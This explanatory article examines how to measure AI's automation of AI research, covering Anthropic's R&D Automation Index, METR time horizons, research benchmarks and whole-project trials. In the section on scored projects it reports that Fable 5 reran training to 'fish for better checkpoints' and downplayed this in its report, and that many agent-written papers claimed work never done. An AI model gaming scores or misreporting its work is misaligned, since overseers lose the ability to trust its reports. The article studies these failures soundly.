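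A harder problem is that nobody knows which of the sixty-odd tasks AI would have to take over before its progress sped up dramatically. Some may not need automating. For example, human researchers write memos to tell colleagues what an experiment showed, but AI systems may have other ways to pass on results. Epoch AI also concedes that future AI might improve itself by methods quite unlike today's research, and a list based on human work would then miss most of what mattered.

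According to Owen, economists' attempts to predict automation in a similar way, by rating the features of tasks or matching tasks to patents, explained only perhaps 1–10% of the changes in hiring and wages during earlier waves of automation. Rating what AI does now should be easier than forecasting what machines will be able to do, as those economists did, at least for someone who can see the work.

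### Anthropic's index

Toner and colleagues found that public evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published one of the most detailed of these releases, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's own work on Epoch AI's scale.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages, and other documents. It grouped these tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail. The 378 categories at the finest level cover an average of about 40 sampled tasks each. Claude investigated how people and AI do the work in the categories, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

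| Automation level | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| 5. Autonomous | None |
| 4. Leads | About 26% |
| 3. Collaborates | More than 64% |
| 0–2. Assists or less | Less than 10% |

The level 3 figure follows from Anthropic's statement that more than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above. In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work.

The same ratings could therefore support a claim that AI has automated none, 26% or over 90% of Anthropic's research, depending on which level counts as automated. Anthropic's choice of level 4 is a reasonable compromise, but a person still supervises, corrects and approves the work at that level, so the 26% figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the work happens without people.

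It is also compatible with much higher figures for code. Park (2026) notes in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the announcement, that Anthropic had already put Claude's share of its merged code at more than 80%. A task remains at level 3 even if Claude writes nearly all the code, as long as a person directs it closely and makes the decisions along the way.

The levels describe who does the work, so they can't be converted directly into a speed-up. Claude might halve the time a task takes while only assisting, or lead a task that people could already do in five minutes. It would also be a mistake to put 26% into Amdahl's formula as the share of work that AI affects, because AI helps with most of the other 74% too.

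### How much each task counts

Anyone who adds up ratings has to decide how much weight to give each task, and the choice can change the result a lot. IT之家 explains how Anthropic collected and rated its tasks but not how it weighted them. Suppose a research team spends 100 hours a week on six tasks, and its managers have divided 100 points among the tasks by how much each affects the success of the research.

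| Task | Automation level | Hours | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which experiments to run | 2 | 5 | 35 |
| Design the experiments | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Write the code | 4 | 40 | 15 |
| Monitor the runs | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| Interpret the results | 3 | 15 | 20 |
| Write up the results | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| **Share that AI leads** | | **60%** | **20%** |

In this invented example, AI leads two of the six tasks, so its share by simple count is 33%. With the same ratings, weighting by hours raises the share to 60%, and weighting by importance lowers it to 20%. The pattern matches what Owen's researchers described, which is that the work that is easiest for AI takes up a lot of time, while the most important decisions are quick.

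Although a simple count is the easiest to calculate, it is the hardest to defend because it gives a five-minute chore the same weight as a month of engineering. Weighting tasks by hours avoids that problem, and Chan and colleagues recommend tracking how researchers divide their time. But as with Amdahl's formula, the hours must come from before AI sped up the work, or the speedup itself could lower the score. If AI cut the hours that people spend on coding and monitoring in the example to a quarter, the share would fall from 60% to 27%.

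Importance is closest to what people want to know, but it can't be measured directly, as time can. Managers might ask how much the research would suffer if somebody did a task badly for a month, and two sensible managers could give very different answers. For its Economic Index, a study of AI in the wider economy, Anthropic estimated how much of each occupation Claude can perform by weighting tasks by both their importance within the job and Claude's success rate. Including success rates changed the apparent pattern of which jobs AI affects.

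Counting each of the 15,000 sampled tasks equally instead would give more weight to work that comes up often in the records, but it would probably make the total too high. Decisions probably take up little room in work records, as they do in OpenAI's count of text, so the sample would contain too few of them, and they are the work that AI seems least likely to lead.

### A jump at the cut-off

A cut-off can turn steady progress into a sudden jump, so the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months need not reflect an equally sudden rise in ability. Suppose the judge could score in tenths instead of whole numbers, and a company has 100 equally weighted tasks, with ten at 3.0, ten at 3.1 and so on up to 3.9. AI leads none of them. A new model then raises every score by 0.3. Thirty tasks reach level 4, and the share that AI leads goes from zero to 30%, although the average score has only risen from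 3.45 to 3.75.

AI can also improve a lot without changing the share at level 4 or above, for example by going from barely leading a task to needing almost no supervision. Anthropic's next few readings could rise sharply, because more than 64% of its research was at level 3, one level below the cut-off, in August. One good model could double the share if much of that work is close to level 4, but several good models might barely move it if most of the work has only just reached level 3.

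The two published points are a poor basis for a forecast. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 100% in early 2028. If the share instead keeps multiplying at the same rate, it reaches 100% in November 2026.

An average level would move more smoothly than a share with a cut-off at level 4. Anthropic's published shares imply an average between about 3.0 and 3.3 in August, depending on the exact levels of the lowest-rated tasks. But an average assumes that the step from level 1 to 2 matters as much as the step from 3 to 4, which is hard to believe. At level 3 a person still makes the decisions, while at level 4 that person mostly checks the AI's decisions. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the risk that AI moves from collaborating to leading and makes more consequential decisions, such as which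 direction research should take. The cut-off at level 4 is therefore sensible for someone worried about human control.

Whether it is dangerous for an AI to lead a task depends on the task. An AI that leads the monitoring of training runs has much less influence over the future of AI than one that leads the choice of research direction, but both count towards the 26%.

### Claude as its own judge

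Anthropic used its own product, Claude, both to investigate the work and to rate it. The company also has an interest in the result, because a fast-rising share is good advertising for Claude and supports Dario Amodei's call for AI companies to coordinate a slowdown, which he made days before Anthropic published the index. None of this shows that Anthropic distorted the figure, but it is a good reason for someone else to check it.

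Because the judge is separate from the investigator, it can catch conclusions that don't follow from the evidence. The separation helps less with blind spots that two Claude models may share. Both could, for example, overrate automation by trusting an agent's confident report of finished work and missing the engineer who quietly repaired it afterwards. They could also underrate automation if a person's name is on work that an agent did almost alone.

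Random mistakes by the judge could also bias the result. Suppose Claude really leads 20% of the tasks and collaborates on another 70%, and the judge confuses the two levels one time in ten. The judge would wrongly remove 2 points from the share that Claude leads and wrongly add 7, so the reported figure would be 25%. The errors inflate the figure because Claude collaborates on many more tasks than it leads.

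February's share of less than one percent is some reassurance that mistakes are not this common. If they had been, the share would have been several percent, assuming that the same judge rated February's work and that most of that work was already collaborative. This reassurance is weaker if the judge, like people, errs mainly on borderline tasks, because February probably had fewer of them.

Anthropic could test Claude as a judge by picking a few hundred tasks at random, asking the people who did them to assign levels without seeing Claude's ratings, and publishing how often the two agreed, especially on the boundary between levels 3 and 4. The researchers might be wrong too, out of pride or poor memory, but they would probably make different mistakes from Claude's. Park says outside verification requires a method that companies share and a check of the judge by a third party or another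 company's model. Anthropic held a workshop where outside experts looked for weaknesses in its proposed measurements, but even a sound method can produce bad ratings. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several independent organisations monitor figures such as these, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors, and they could compare Claude's ratings with the researchers'.

### When the work changes

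A list of tasks describes research at one moment, but AI changes which tasks research involves. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because it ignores how AI changes the work a company does.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a trend. Suppose AI leads three of a company's ten research tasks, and over the next year it comes to lead two more. On the original list, its share rises from 30% to 50%. That same year, the company drops two of the tasks AI led, perhaps because agents no longer need written summaries, and people take on three new ones, such as reviewing agents' work and deciding what agents may access. On an updated list, AI leads three of eleven tasks, so its share falls to 27%.

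Both lists are valid, but the original shows how much of the old work AI has taken over, while the updated one shows how much of today's work still needs people. Statisticians who measure inflation have the same problem, because shoppers change what they buy. They periodically update the basket of goods and price the old and new baskets for the same month, so that they can join the two series. Anthropic could likewise rate an old and a new task list for the same month.

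The February figure already has a version of this problem. Anthropic sampled its tasks from July records. If it rated February's work using that sample, it left out tasks that people had stopped doing by July. If it used a separate February sample, part of the rise to 26% may come from a change in the mix of tasks.

Changing the judge would cause a similar problem. Anthropic will want to use its newest model, but a newer Claude might interpret "leads" more strictly or find evidence that the old one missed. Whenever the judge changes, the new one should also re-rate an earlier month, so that readers can tell whether a change in the ratings comes from research automation or from the new judge.

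If Anthropic keeps the list, the weights, the cut-off and the judge fixed, the index can still show when AI takes over more of the work. As long as no task falls below level 4 after reaching it, the share of work that AI leads can't fall, whatever weights are chosen. Only the size of the rise depends on the weights. The index is therefore much better for tracking one company over time than for comparing two companies that divide up and record their work differently.

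The ratings for the 378 individual categories are more useful than the total. A reader who cares about speed could weight the tasks by hours, and one who cares about human control could look only at the decisions. Both could see whether automation was spreading from coding to deciding what to code, which a rise in the total from 26% to, say, 40% would not show.

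## Benchmarks and the length of task AI can complete

Ratings of how far AI leads a research task, such as those in a task list, are partly a matter of opinion. A benchmark leaves less room for opinion because it gives every AI system the same tasks and scores the results by the same rule, so researchers can repeat the test on each new model. But the tasks have to be small and clear enough to score, which excludes much of research.

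### Small pieces of research

Four benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 test different pieces of AI research.

| Benchmark | What the AI gets | Measure of success | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine-learning problems | Score on each problem, compared with human experts | Four times the experts' score when both had 2 hours; half their score when both had 32 |
| MLE-bench | 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions | Whether the entry would have won a medal | At least a bronze medal in 16.9% of contests |
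| CORE-Bench | The code and data behind published papers | Correct answers about the results after rerunning the code | About 20% |
| PaperBench | 20 machine-learning papers, without their authors' code | Share of a long marking scheme that the AI's own version satisfies | 21% |

One RE-Bench problem starts with a script that gives a language model extra training. The AI has to speed up the script without changing what it produces, and a faster script gets a higher score. METR, which built the benchmark, had 61 experts make 71 attempts of eight hours each. AI agents from 2024 were ahead of the experts at two hours, but the experts made better use of extra time.

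MLE-bench results can be compared with existing human results, because many people entered the original contests. However, good solutions to some of these contests are public, so a model may have seen them in training.

CORE-Bench and PaperBench both test whether an AI can reproduce published research. PaperBench is much harder because the AI has to write the code from the paper's description, rather than get someone else's code running. Another language model then marks the result against thousands of small requirements. Even people with PhDs in machine learning reached only about 41% on three of the papers in 48 hours. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) takes up the same problem in other sciences.

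All four benchmarks mostly cover the "build", "run" and "analyse" stages of Epoch AI's task list. The people who made them chose which problems were worth solving, so a perfect score would be little evidence that an AI can choose a research direction.

AI has improved so quickly that tests like these soon become saturated, meaning that the leading models all score too high for the test to show which is better. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, scores on CORE-Bench rose from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months. Scores on SWE-bench, which gives a model a real bug report and checks its repair with the software project's own tests, rose from low single digits to saturation in two years. A test can also become saturated below 100%. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a quiz on subjects from history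 to law, contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating.

A high score can also exaggerate how useful the work is. METR's *Notes* describe a study of recent agents' code fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those fixes.

### Speeding up training code

One of Anthropic's tests has no fixed maximum score. With each model release, Anthropic gives the new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

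Anthropic calls the newer result superhuman, which seems fair for this one task. But its human comparison only covers a fourfold gain, so it is unclear how long a person would need to reach a 52-fold gain, or whether anyone could. The result also depends on how slow the starting code was. Engineers have presumably already tuned the code that trains Anthropic's largest models, which would leave Claude much less to gain there. The test is therefore better evidence of progress between models than of how much faster Anthropic can now train models.

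### How METR calculates a time horizon

A 21% score on PaperBench can't be compared directly with a 52-fold gain on training code. METR's time horizon puts tasks on a common scale by measuring their difficulty as the time they take people to complete. An AI's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

The calculation starts with how long people take to complete each task. The original version, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a certain kind of script, and the longest take many hours, including the seven RE-Bench problems. Skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour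 and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

The AI then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. RE-Bench problems have no natural pass mark, so Kwa and colleagues set one at the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

AI tends to fail more often as tasks get longer. To describe this, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from 8 hours to 16. It can be written as:

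p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and b sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h, because when t equals h the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or one half. METR chooses the values of h and b that best fit each AI's successes and failures.

The 80% horizon is the length at which (t/h)^b equals one quarter, because 1/(1 + ¼) is 0.8. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, b is about 0.86. An AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have these chances:

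| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 31% |
| 160 hours | 12% |

The same curve puts the 99% horizon at less than five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks to measure them accurately, so this figure is only a rough illustration. Still, it shows that someone who needs nearly perfect reliability can use a model with a 16-hour horizon only for much shorter tasks.

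METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long an AI can work by itself, and that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The 50% chance is an average over tasks of that length, some of which a model completes much more reliably than others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore help with only some of the tasks it failed.

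### From two seconds to a working week

The horizon has grown enormously since 2019. Most of the figures below come from Lee's summary of METR's results.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

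Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. They suspected that growth had sped up in 2024, but had data from only a few models. Results from later models supported this suspicion. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from early 2026, puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months.

To find the task length at which an AI's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the AI fails as well as tasks that it passes. The original set had only 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more, half of them from RE-Bench. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, including 31 of that length, but the models soon became too capable for this set as well. Its hardest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of them in February.

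METR's estimates become less precise as its tasks saturate, whereas scores on an ordinary benchmark bunch together near the top. The interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate, which he remembered as 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. For Mythos Preview the interval was 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

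The 80% horizon gives some reason to doubt the recent jumps. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* point out that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon rose above the earlier trend, while its 80% horizon stayed close to trend. The two horizons had previously grown at almost the same rate, so part of the jump at 50% could be noise.

METR extended its tests again in November 2026, in the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and others that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person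 about a working week. The same report puts the doubling time at 3.6 months.

### Extending the trend by a year

If the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026 and doubles every 105 days, it would double about 3.5 times in a year. That is roughly an 11-fold increase, to about 178 hours by April 2027. Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours, so AI would go from tasks that take two working days to tasks that take a month.

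The result depends heavily on the starting point and the doubling time, so the table uses the central figure for Mythos Preview and both ends of its interval, along with the recent doubling time and the slower one from 2025.

| Horizon in April 2026 | A year later, doubling every 105 days | A year later, doubling every 207 days |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 95 hours | 29 hours |
| 16 hours | 178 hours | 54 hours |
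| 55 hours | 612 hours | 187 hours |

Astra, which came out about five months after Mythos Preview, provides an early check on the 105-day trend. The trend would have predicted a little over 40 hours, which is close to the estimate for Astra of one working week. This is some support for the trend but not a precise test, because the 16 hours for Mythos Preview were a minimum, the estimate for Astra is a round, second-hand figure, and METR had changed its tasks in between.

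The horizon will reach 178 hours only if the recent pace lasts. *METR Time Horizons* links that pace to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning will by then take up a large part of companies' computing budgets and can't keep growing as fast. If the 3.6-month figure is right, there was little sign of a slowdown by November. Kwa and colleagues think progress could speed up once AI automates more AI research.

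Difficulty also has to keep rising with task length in roughly the same way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this on METR's 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of task length. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

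This may explain part of the apparent acceleration. By Anthropic's figures, the task length for the best Claude model rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours a year after that. It doubled every 2.7 months in the first year, when much of the increase was in the flat region, and every 4 months in the second. Even the slower rate is much faster than the old trend, so the flat region can't explain the whole acceleration.

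Confirming a horizon of 178 hours would be expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR usually times about four people on each task, which would bring the cost to $32,000 per task. Few experienced programmers can take weeks off from their jobs. According to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, even the existing, incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years to collect.

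METR can save money by estimating how long tasks would take people instead of timing them, but the time horizon then depends partly on guesswork. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR already uses an expert's estimate for 29% of its tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that long tasks are more likely to have estimated times.

### Why a horizon is not a share

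A time horizon gives the chance of success on a task of a certain length. To work out what share of AI research is automated, we would also need to know how much of the research consists of tasks of each length. Suppose two research teams use the AI with the 16-hour horizon from the earlier table, and count each hour of work as automated in proportion to the AI's chance of completing the task.

| Length of task | Chance of success | Team A's hours | Team B's hours |
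|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 10% |
| 8 hours | 64% | 25% | 10% |
| 40 hours | 31% | 25% | 20% |
| 160 hours | 12% | 25% | 60% |
| **Share automated** | | **50%** | **29%** |

The same AI automates half of Team A's work and less than a third of Team B's. Team B could automate more by breaking its long projects into pieces, checking each piece and asking the AI to redo the failures. But METR chooses tasks that people can't easily split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, while debugging a complex system can count as one long task if each repair reveals a new fault.

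METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and can be scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. AI did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but it was improving at a similar rate on both. This suggests that AI's performance on real work may lag behind its performance on the benchmark, but that AI could eventually do that work too.

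METR also takes its human times from people it hires who have never seen the project before and who get the same instructions as the AI. When Kwa and colleagues tried real tasks from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that METR counts as 16 hours long might take an experienced member of the team about one to three hours. This matters a lot for AI research, because the researchers whose work AI might take over know their company's code and past experiments very well.

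Tests on everyday work support the same conclusion. Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*, Hong (2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

The largest reported gap is in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, METR-style horizons for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because he estimated the METR-style horizons from a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Some internal requests may also have been impossible for anyone to complete. Even so, a gap this large is a strong reason not to apply a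 benchmark horizon directly to a company's own research.

### How well the trend has held up

Most of these objections are about the level of the horizon. The growth rate is more reliable, because an error that affects every model equally doesn't change it. If METR chose tasks that are unusually easy for AI given their length, all the horizons would be too long, but they would still double at the same rate.

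*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results, treating the human completion times as uncertain. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have given its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested. That would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be even faster than the chart suggests. Nguyen and Fithian criticise how METR estimates individual horizons but don't dispute the exponential growth.

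Other evidence supports the trend. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) argues that such a clear trend across very different tasks suggests that METR is measuring something real. Epoch AI's capability index, which draws on many other benchmarks, also began rising faster in early 2024. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

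The horizon has grown faster than the original trend of doubling every seven months. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025. At the original rate, the best models would have reached about six hours a year later, but METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Cotra also underestimated the growth, even though she had allowed for some acceleration. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. If the reports about Astra are right, the horizon had reached about 40 hours by September.

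## Trials of whole research projects and research judgment

By September 2026, AI could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as long as the instructions were clear and the results were easy to score. A research project can last months, and usually lacks both clear instructions and an easy way to score results. Someone has to choose a question, notice when an approach has failed, and decide when a result is good enough. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but completing the wrong tasks does little to advance a project.

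### A real question without its answer

The CRUX group, led from Princeton University, tested agents on whole projects with a method called shadow evaluation (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The group gives an agent the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, and that paper's authors grade the paper the agent writes as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question. Ordinary peer review is less reliable. Experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the papers that the first accepted.

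The first question was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns during training. The second was how to build a detector that, without access to the correct answers, warns when new data has made a certain kind of model less accurate.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, general-purpose software for running agents. Each had $3,000 to spend on Claude, separate credit for renting chips, full control of a computer, and access to the internet. Each agent could also start other agents to help and get AI reviews of its drafts. The original authors helped set the budgets. The deadline was five days, but CRUX added a sixth because both agents had submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer rated "weak reject". People also fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable rewrite.

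| | Personality traits | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did the engineering well. They impressed the authors by debugging rented machines, running hundreds of experiments and reviewing the literature. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas.

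### Where the projects went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures: poor judgment about what is publishable, uncreative responses to problems, failure to backtrack, poor use of resources, and drifting from instructions.

The agents drew broad conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial data. When a few signals from inside the model failed to reveal a loss of accuracy, the detector agent concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap".

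The agents' AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never accepted a draft. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although the work needed a better experiment or a different approach. The detector agent considered six approaches and gave up on all six within 14 hours. It spent the remaining time, more than four days, on a paper about why they had failed.

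The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from records of human work. Both final papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

To check whether OpenClaw or Claude caused the first agent's problems, CRUX gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent had the opposite budget problem: it spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. It found a realistic dataset, which the first agent had mostly done without, but it also ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new.

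Better software might still help. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, cites an expert who thinks tighter controls on the agent would solve some of the problems. CRUX had already asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the set-up after pilot runs, but Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single run. The agents it was supposed to fix had behaved in much the same way.

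### What two papers can establish

If agents can write an acceptable paper on a share p of such questions, the chance that they fail on two questions is (1 − p)², which is 49% if p is 0.3 and 25% if p is 0.5. This chance falls below 5% only if p is above about 0.78, so two rejections rule out little except very high success rates. They are consistent with the forecasts of twelve CRUX collaborators, whose median estimate of the chance of acceptance was 30%.

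The reviews and logs are stronger evidence than the count. Neither paper came close to acceptance, and similar mistakes appeared in every run, including the pilots. This shows that an agent can do all the engineering and still fail at the research, but not how often this happens or whether agents would also fail at more routine projects.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers in mind. One remarked privately that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", an objection an ordinary reviewer could not have made. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They published the reviews and invited other experts to judge the work. Giving researchers new to the question the same six days would add a useful human comparison.

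Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the trials on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but they don't appear to have published the results yet. The two rejections are therefore weak evidence about the best models of December 2026.

### Projects that come with a score

Agents have done much better on at least one long project with a numerical target. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result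 didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a training method, then compared the results with a human method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Each model got 3,000 hours of chip time. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gains, after an adjustment for the slowness of Sol's method, and Fable 5 achieved none.

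Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model, but barely mentioned the repeats in its final report. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) found similar problems in other sciences. Nine agents wrote 135 papers following up on research done at US national laboratories. None met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. CRUX found no such deception in its two final papers, perhaps because it had told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work.

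Epoch AI also tried newer models, but the training data for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 probably included the human paper. Even so, neither model fully matched the paper's results, which suggests that carrying out a good idea can be as hard for AI as coming up with one.

### Picking the better of two ideas

Some tests measure research judgment on its own. To test its automated scientist, the Tokyo company Sakana AI picked three of 256 candidate papers by hand, and one of the three passed review at a workshop. Trying hundreds of ideas to find a good one is expensive, so *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could predict which ideas would work.

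Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas to predict which idea in each pair had scored better on a set of benchmarks. Both ideas came from the same paper and might be, for example, two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The model, which also had a tool for finding earlier papers, was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. On 45 pairs about language models, it was right 64.4% of the time, while a majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

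The gap on those 45 pairs is only seven questions, and the experts spent about nine minutes on each. Published papers may also contain hints about which idea their authors preferred. Wen and colleagues therefore added 33 pairs from unpublished projects, and the system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

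Models without the special training scored around 50%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. This may understate the models' ability, because the researchers asked every question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted an inconsistent answer as wrong. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25%.

Even a modest predictor could save a lot of work, since carrying out one of the unpublished ideas took an expert 103 hours on average. If a team can try only one idea from each pair, a predictor with 64% accuracy would pick the better one 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But someone still has to think of the ideas and decide whether the benchmarks measure something worth improving.

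### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested the smaller decisions researchers make all day. It looked through sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It gave various Claude models the work up to each moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

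Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgment than they do. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If one decision in four were a detour and the rest were strong, a model with these two success rates would beat the researcher 31% of the time. It would win more than half the time only if at least 68% of the decisions were detours.

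The judging may also have favoured Claude, because the judge had information about where the researcher's step had led, but nobody had tried Claude's step, so any flaws in it stayed hidden. This advantage applied to every model, so the improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone.

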